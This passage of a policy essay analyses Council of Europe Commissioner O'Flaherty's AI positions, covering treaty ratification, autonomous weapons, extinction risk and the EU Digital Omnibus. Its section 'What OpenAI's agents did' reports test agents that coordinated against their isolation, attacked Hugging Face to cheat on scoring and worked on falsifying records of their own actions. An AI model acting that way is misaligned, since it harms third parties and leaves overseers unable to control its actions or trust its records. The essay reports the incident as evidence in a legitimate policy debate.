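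Lack of time explains the vague principles well, but not the clause on private companies, since a sentence applying the treaty to everyone would have been quicker to write. Finke's second argument explains that clause better. Legal scholar Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also relates the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated. The concession may prove worthwhile if it persuades countries with few AI rules to accept some. So far it has brought signatures from the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, but none of them has ratified the treaty.

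### One ratification out of five

A government that signs a treaty indicates that it intends to join and must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It takes on the treaty's obligations only when it ratifies, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the Framework Convention before it can take effect. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

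As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

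Finke said that the EU had signed on behalf of its 27 member states and that they would not ratify separately. That leaves 19 of the Council of Europe's 46 members that could ratify. Fifteen of them have signed; Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino have all signed, so these three very small states and one other could bring the treaty into force. The Conference of the Parties could then start work, but the treaty would cover few people beyond those already covered by the EU's ratification.

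Switzerland shows why ratification takes time. Its government decided in February 2025 to join the treaty and change Swiss law where necessary. It planned to have a draft ready for public consultation by the end of 2026, after which parliament must consider the matter. Participants at a conference in Zurich on 7 September 2026 were still discussing the country's path to ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). A state that adapts its laws first will need longer than one that declares its existing laws sufficient, so slow ratification does not necessarily mean indifference. The United Kingdom, which signed on the first day, has not ratified either.

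O'Flaherty is right that the treaty creates no enforceable duties until it is in force. "Comes to nothing" is a slight overstatement, since any public body can already use HUDERIA, and the treaty gave the EU a reason to commit internationally to rules it had adopted at home. But without the Conference of the Parties, no government has to explain to the others what it has done.

### Security and defence

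Even if every state ratified the treaty, it would not cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI. It does not apply to research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. States also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover matters of national defence at all.

*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024), a critical legal analysis, treats the national security clause as a blanket exemption. This is fair with regard to the treaty's own duties, and the exemption applies even when a private company does the work. But exempt activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and the treaty still covers ordinary police work. It applies when the police use facial recognition to find a burglar,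 but if an intelligence service uses the same software to find a suspected spy, the government may set aside the treaty, though not the European Convention on Human Rights. The problem is that the government itself initially decides which kind of case it is dealing with, often in secret.

The drafters took the wording of the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's scope. International humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict, still applies to military AI. But new binding rules on AI weapons would have to come from elsewhere, and O'Flaherty has looked to the United Nations for them.

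### The call to "disarm AI"

On 13 November 2026, three days before governments were due to meet in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, O'Flaherty (2026), in *AI in conflict*, asked readers to imagine algorithmic profiling turning the selection of military targets into an automated "factory of targets". According to the fullest account of his statement, a Hungarian news agency report published by Ancsy (2026), in *Európa Tanács*, he said that armed forces already use weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. For O'Flaherty, the question is now whether people supervise a military system's AI well enough to keep its use lawful, rather than whether the system uses AI at all. He wanted the Geneva meeting to help establish a legal rule that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of force and take responsibility for it.

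His title is worded more strongly than this demand. Pope Leo XIV had already called for AI to be disarmed in May 2026. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) proposes taking the pope literally, with a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limits the rest. O'Flaherty accepted that uncrewed and AI-supported systems can help protect civilians or reduce military casualties if armed forces use them responsibly. But he objected that such systems are often opaque and unpredictable, that they may rely on outdated or biased data, and that errors have already had devastating results. He also warned that technology developed for war can return to civilian life, where people may use it to manipulate information or disrupt infrastructure.

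The military case is strongest in Ukraine, which is fighting a larger invader. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that ground robots there mainly carry supplies to the infantry and evacuate people. Soldiers then don't have to make those trips under fire. Autonomy also helps in combat, because a drone that can steer itself to its target still works after the enemy jams its radio link. Benjamin Tallis of Helsing, a German company that sells military AI, argues in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that democracies must not lose an AI arms race to authoritarian states. He sees autonomous systems as a development of existing command structures, in which commanders already delegate decisions. Helsing has a commercial interest in his argument, but a government that expects an attack cannot simply ignore it.

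Nothing O'Flaherty asked for would rule out supply robots; the dispute is about letting machines choose whom to attack. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross objects that the person who activates an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike. Comparing the weapon to a soldier under command is weak here, because a commander can question and punish a soldier who shoots a civilian.

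AI can also weaken human control where a person formally makes every decision. Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) that AI is shortening the time between identifying a target and striking it. Participants in UN talks said faster decisions leave less time for informed judgment and raise the risk of escalation and civilian deaths, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. An officer who has to approve 100 proposed targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each. Armies buy these systems for their speed, so a rule that guarantees enough time for a real check would reduce the military advantage they provide. States will be reluctant to accept such a rule unless their adversaries do too.

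The Geneva meeting was the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty under which states could negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons. The UN and the Red Cross had jointly called it "the clearest path available" to binding rules. States decide by consensus, so one government can block a result. On 24 November, four days after the meeting was scheduled to end, Spoljaric (2026, *ICRC president*) told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

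## Disputes over advanced AI and deregulation

O'Flaherty also insists on human control of civilian AI, where his office has become involved in two further disputes, over whether governments should worry that AI could cause human extinction and whether the EU should loosen its digital rules. Most of what the office has published on these disputes comes from two consultations he chaired in Paris in 2025.

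### The experts and the campaigners

Twelve outside experts, none from a campaign group, attended the consultation of 27 and 28 May, in person or online. Six worked at universities, and the others included people from Microsoft, the World Economic Forum, the Holy See and FRA. Eight civil society organisations and no companies attended the meeting on 6 and 7 November. The organisations included the digital rights group Access Now, the privacy campaigners noyb, the children's charity 5Rights and StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking project.

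The experts' findings appear in the Commissioner's report *The Human Line* (2025). They were concerned about "careless speech", meaning chatbot answers that sound confident but are subtly wrong, incomplete or one-sided. For example, a chatbot might explain a tenant's rights clearly but leave out the one exception that applies, and only someone who already knew the law would notice. The experts also warned that language models can combine scattered personal data into "data cages", detailed profiles that predict what people will buy, watch or react to. They acknowledged claims that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, but feared that they would isolate people further in the long run. They thought children, old people and the bereaved were most at risk.

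The civil society groups paid more attention to deliberate misuse. According to the Commissioner's report *Governing Generative AI* (2026), they described websites that pose as newspapers to dominate the news about Russia's war against Ukraine, and deepfakes meant to sway elections. They linked chatbots and other algorithms to addictive use and mental health problems in children, but they were wary of banning children from social media and preferred requiring companies to prove that their products are safe. They also pointed out that a company cannot easily remove personal data from a model it has already trained, so an objection may come too late. They wanted companies to ask for consent first.

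Neither report cites studies for most of these warnings, so the warnings are expert opinion rather than measurements of harm. The point about consent is the best supported, because it follows from how companies train models.

Both reports are chairperson's summaries, but only *Governing Generative AI* carries a disclaimer that its views do not necessarily represent O'Flaherty's position. In the Commissioner's press release on *The human line* (2025), O'Flaherty called that report's conclusions "a clear mandate for action". It is fair to attribute those conclusions to his office, though he may not personally agree with every sentence. His statements when each report came out are the safest guide to his own views.

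### Are Europe's AI rules sufficient?

The office published the experts' conclusion that Europe's current rules are sufficient to deal with the human rights risks of emerging AI. Four months later, it published the civil society groups' list of gaps.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the difference between a law and its enforcement. The groups cited Clearview AI, which processed biometric data from images of people's faces. After a non-governmental organisation complained in four countries, data protection authorities found that the company had no legal basis for doing so. The law was adequate, but authorities struggle to enforce such decisions against companies with no base in the EU. The groups also said that enforcement bodies lack resources.

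Other gaps are in the law itself, and better funding for regulators would not close them. The groups said that independent researchers and campaigners have no clear legal route to investigate how organisations use AI in practice, and that military and security uses often escape regulation.

The experts' own recommendations also undercut their conclusion that Europe's rules are already sufficient. They asked for a liability framework for harm caused by general-purpose AI, clearer rules on how providers should help users interpret content, and new guardrails for military and security uses, none of which Europe would need if that conclusion were right. It would have been more accurate to call the existing laws a good foundation.

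O'Flaherty's own statements are easier to reconcile, because he wanted governments to apply existing laws on both occasions. In October 2025 he called the framework "robust" and said the immediate challenge was "driving effective implementation". In a March 2026 press release he described consistent enforcement of EU data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act as "a prerequisite for trust". But "robust" was generous, since nobody had ratified the Framework Convention, which he named as one of the framework's two anchors. Two months later he told the London conference that Europe was bad at overseeing military and security uses of AI.

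### Extinction and artificial general intelligence

*The Human Line* also says that fears that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it loosely defines as human-like intelligence, could lead to extinction distract from "the real challenges". It describes Europe's existing instruments as robust enough for any technology that might count as AGI. The same paragraph lists the most notable risks of such technology as loss of human control, widespread AI-enabled hacking and the concentration of power.

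There is a good case for putting present harms first. Parliamentary committees have limited time, and an afternoon on superintelligence leaves less of it for people whom a benefits agency has wrongly accused of fraud. Present harms also leave evidence, such as error rates and court files, so a regulator can find out whether a remedy worked. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way. Companies may welcome a debate about distant dangers if it draws attention away from their liability for current products. Many protections against present harms, such as testing and the power to switch a system off, should also help with more capable systems.

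Researchers who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously can accept nearly all of this and still reject the conclusion. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, signed a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The usual argument is that a very capable system with a goal its developers did not intend would have reason to gain resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. If it succeeded, nobody could correct the mistake. Human rights law relies heavily on complaints, judgments and compensation after harm has occurred, and none of these would be available.

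This reply explains why waiting for proof is dangerous, but it doesn't establish how likely the disaster is. Still, *The Human Line* lists loss of control among the most notable risks, and many of these researchers think that is how extinction could happen. The report can't consistently treat concern about extinction as a distraction without arguing that it is very unlikely, and it makes no such argument. Nobody at either consultation represented an organisation devoted to catastrophic risks from AI, which may help explain the omission.

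A human rights office has its own reason to take the question seriously, because states' duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people from harm by companies still applies when a danger threatens everyone. In London, O'Flaherty said that no machine may work without oversight, and he did not repeat the claim about distraction.

### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates advanced AI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack, although they recognised in their written reasoning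 that it was outside their task. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

Loss of control and AI-enabled hacking, which the experts had discussed as risks of future technology, thus occurred together within 14 months of their meeting. The incident is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because the agents were trying to pass a test and, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But it shows that hundreds of agents can cooperate on a project their developer never authorised, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Legislators who study loss of control are therefore dealing with a problem that already exists.

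The investigation had limits. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, relied heavily on AI to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and gave the company the right to redact non-public information. They did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective.

The experts have some reason to be confident in European law. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks to assess. These are sensible duties for a company with agents like OpenAI's.

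Their reach is less certain. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, but the main model in the attack was internal. Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company could argue that the Act does not cover a model it uses only for its own research, however dangerous that model is to others.

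Enforcement also came late. The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine their providers until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested technical standards for these models, according to the updated version of *AI Act* (2025), a guide by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). In the recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU did say that the AI Office, which supervises these models, should get enough money and permanent technical staff. But even if the office were well staffed, a company legally required to keep its agents under control would still need to know how to do so.

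### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Its *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) promised to make compliance cheaper while keeping the same objectives. The European Commission estimated that simplification could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The proposal was part of a wider plan to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized businesses. The employers' federation BusinessEurope welcomed the package in its *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), calling overregulation "a persistent burden" on European companies.

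Late technical standards also gave the Commission a more specific reason to delay parts of the AI Act. These standards turn the Act's general duties into specifications, and the law presumes that a company complies if it follows them. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. Without the standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what a regulator would accept.

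O'Flaherty issued his warning on 17 March 2026, while the EU institutions were still working on the text. Unless the EU handles simplification with care, he said, "it risks sending a disastrous message that human rights are secondary to deregulation". He added that "simplification must not mean the removal of safeguards" and complained that organisations protecting the public interest were losing their funding while others spent millions lobbying for deregulation. He did not call for the package's withdrawal. His position is close to that of the EU's data protection authorities. According to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), they supported the package's aim in January but said the changes must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. EDRi and its partners wanted Parliament to reject the AI part outright.

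Parliament adopted that part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The new law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. It postpones many of those duties to December 2027 and gives makers of products with built-in high-risk AI until August 2028. EDRi warns that companies may rush systems onto the market, because those on sale before the new deadline may escape the full duties unless substantially modified.

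Some of the changes that had worried the civil society groups were softened during the negotiations. The original Act required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The Commission wanted to replace this with a duty on governments and itself to encourage staff training in AI. The final text keeps a vaguer duty on companies, which must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

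A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even if it is meant for a high-risk field such as recruitment. The Commission proposed that providers no longer have to register these systems in a public database. Lawmakers kept the registration requirement, but providers no longer have to publish their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system.

Lawmakers also removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act and left its AI risks mainly to machinery law, which EDRi considers ill-suited to problems such as the surveillance of workers. But they banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026.

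The result is mixed by O'Flaherty's test. The EU postponed more safeguards than it removed, weakened several and added one important prohibition. The delays still matter to people such as a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in 2027. His warning was justified, but "deregulation" describes the Commission's proposal better than the final law.

Other critics think the package changed too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only postpone the problem. Progress on the standards supports the last point. By October 2026, 14 months before the postponed deadline, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. If the rest are late again, companies can use the same argument to ask for another delay.

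The other half of the Omnibus, on data and privacy, is not yet law. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data but make AI training easier, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The civil society groups in Paris had instead asked for consent to be the default for training. A split within Parliament's largest political group has held up the negotiations, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*.

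### Does regulation hold back innovation?

In London, O'Flaherty called the idea that regulation stifles innovation a myth. He asked his audience to imagine Henry Ford telling the British Parliament in 1900 that it needed no rules of the road because each car would regulate itself. The comparison works as an argument against having no rules at all, but it is less useful in the dispute over the Omnibus, where both sides accept the AI Act's basic structure and disagree about how demanding it should be and when it should apply.

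His main example was China, which he described as having the most regulated AI industry in the world and one of the most creative. The experts in Paris had made the same argument about DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. One such case is enough to refute the claim that strict regulation always prevents innovation. But it cannot show how much regulation slows innovation, because nobody can observe the same industry under lighter rules, and China also has a huge domestic market, many engineers and strong state support. Complying with political censorship is also a different task from testing software for discrimination, and the experts noted that China had drawn up its standards without due regard for human rights. The example is therefore weak evidence of how the protections O'Flaherty wants would affect innovation.

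O'Flaherty made a stronger argument when he cited an article by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In his summary, Europe lags behind the United States because of its shallow and fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws, aversion to risk, restrictive immigration policies and lack of a digital single market. American companies dominated the technology industry long before the AI Act, which supports this explanation. But even if these are the main causes, new rules could widen the gap a little, especially for small companies that cannot afford a compliance department.

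O'Flaherty also went too far when he said that these causes have nothing to do with regulation. Bankruptcy and immigration rules are regulation, and the missing single market is partly due to differing national laws. Bradford's list, as he presented it, supports reforming those laws before weakening protections against harmful AI. It even supports keeping the AI Act broad, because one European law is easier for a company to follow than 27 national ones.

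The European Commission's estimates fit this reading. It expects simplifying digital law to save up to €5 billion by 2029, or about €11 for each of the EU's 450 million people. It expects digital business wallets, which would let companies use a single digital identity across the EU, to save up to €150 billion every year. Both figures are forecasts by an institution promoting its own proposals, and administrative savings don't include products that companies never launch because of the rules. Still, the Commission expects far more from making it easier to do business across borders than from simplifying digital law.

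O'Flaherty added that good oversight creates trust, and cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute showing that the British public wants safe and well-regulated AI. People may say this in a survey and still use whichever product is cheapest. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon makes a similar argument on economic grounds, that businesses invest where rules are easy to understand and enforcement is predictable. Berjon also thinks Europe's rules have become complex faster than they have become useful, so the argument supports some simplification. It also counts against changing a law days before its main duties apply, because companies that had prepared on time paid for compliance earlier than they had to. Nobody can yet measure what those duties cost or prevent, because they have never applied to anyone.
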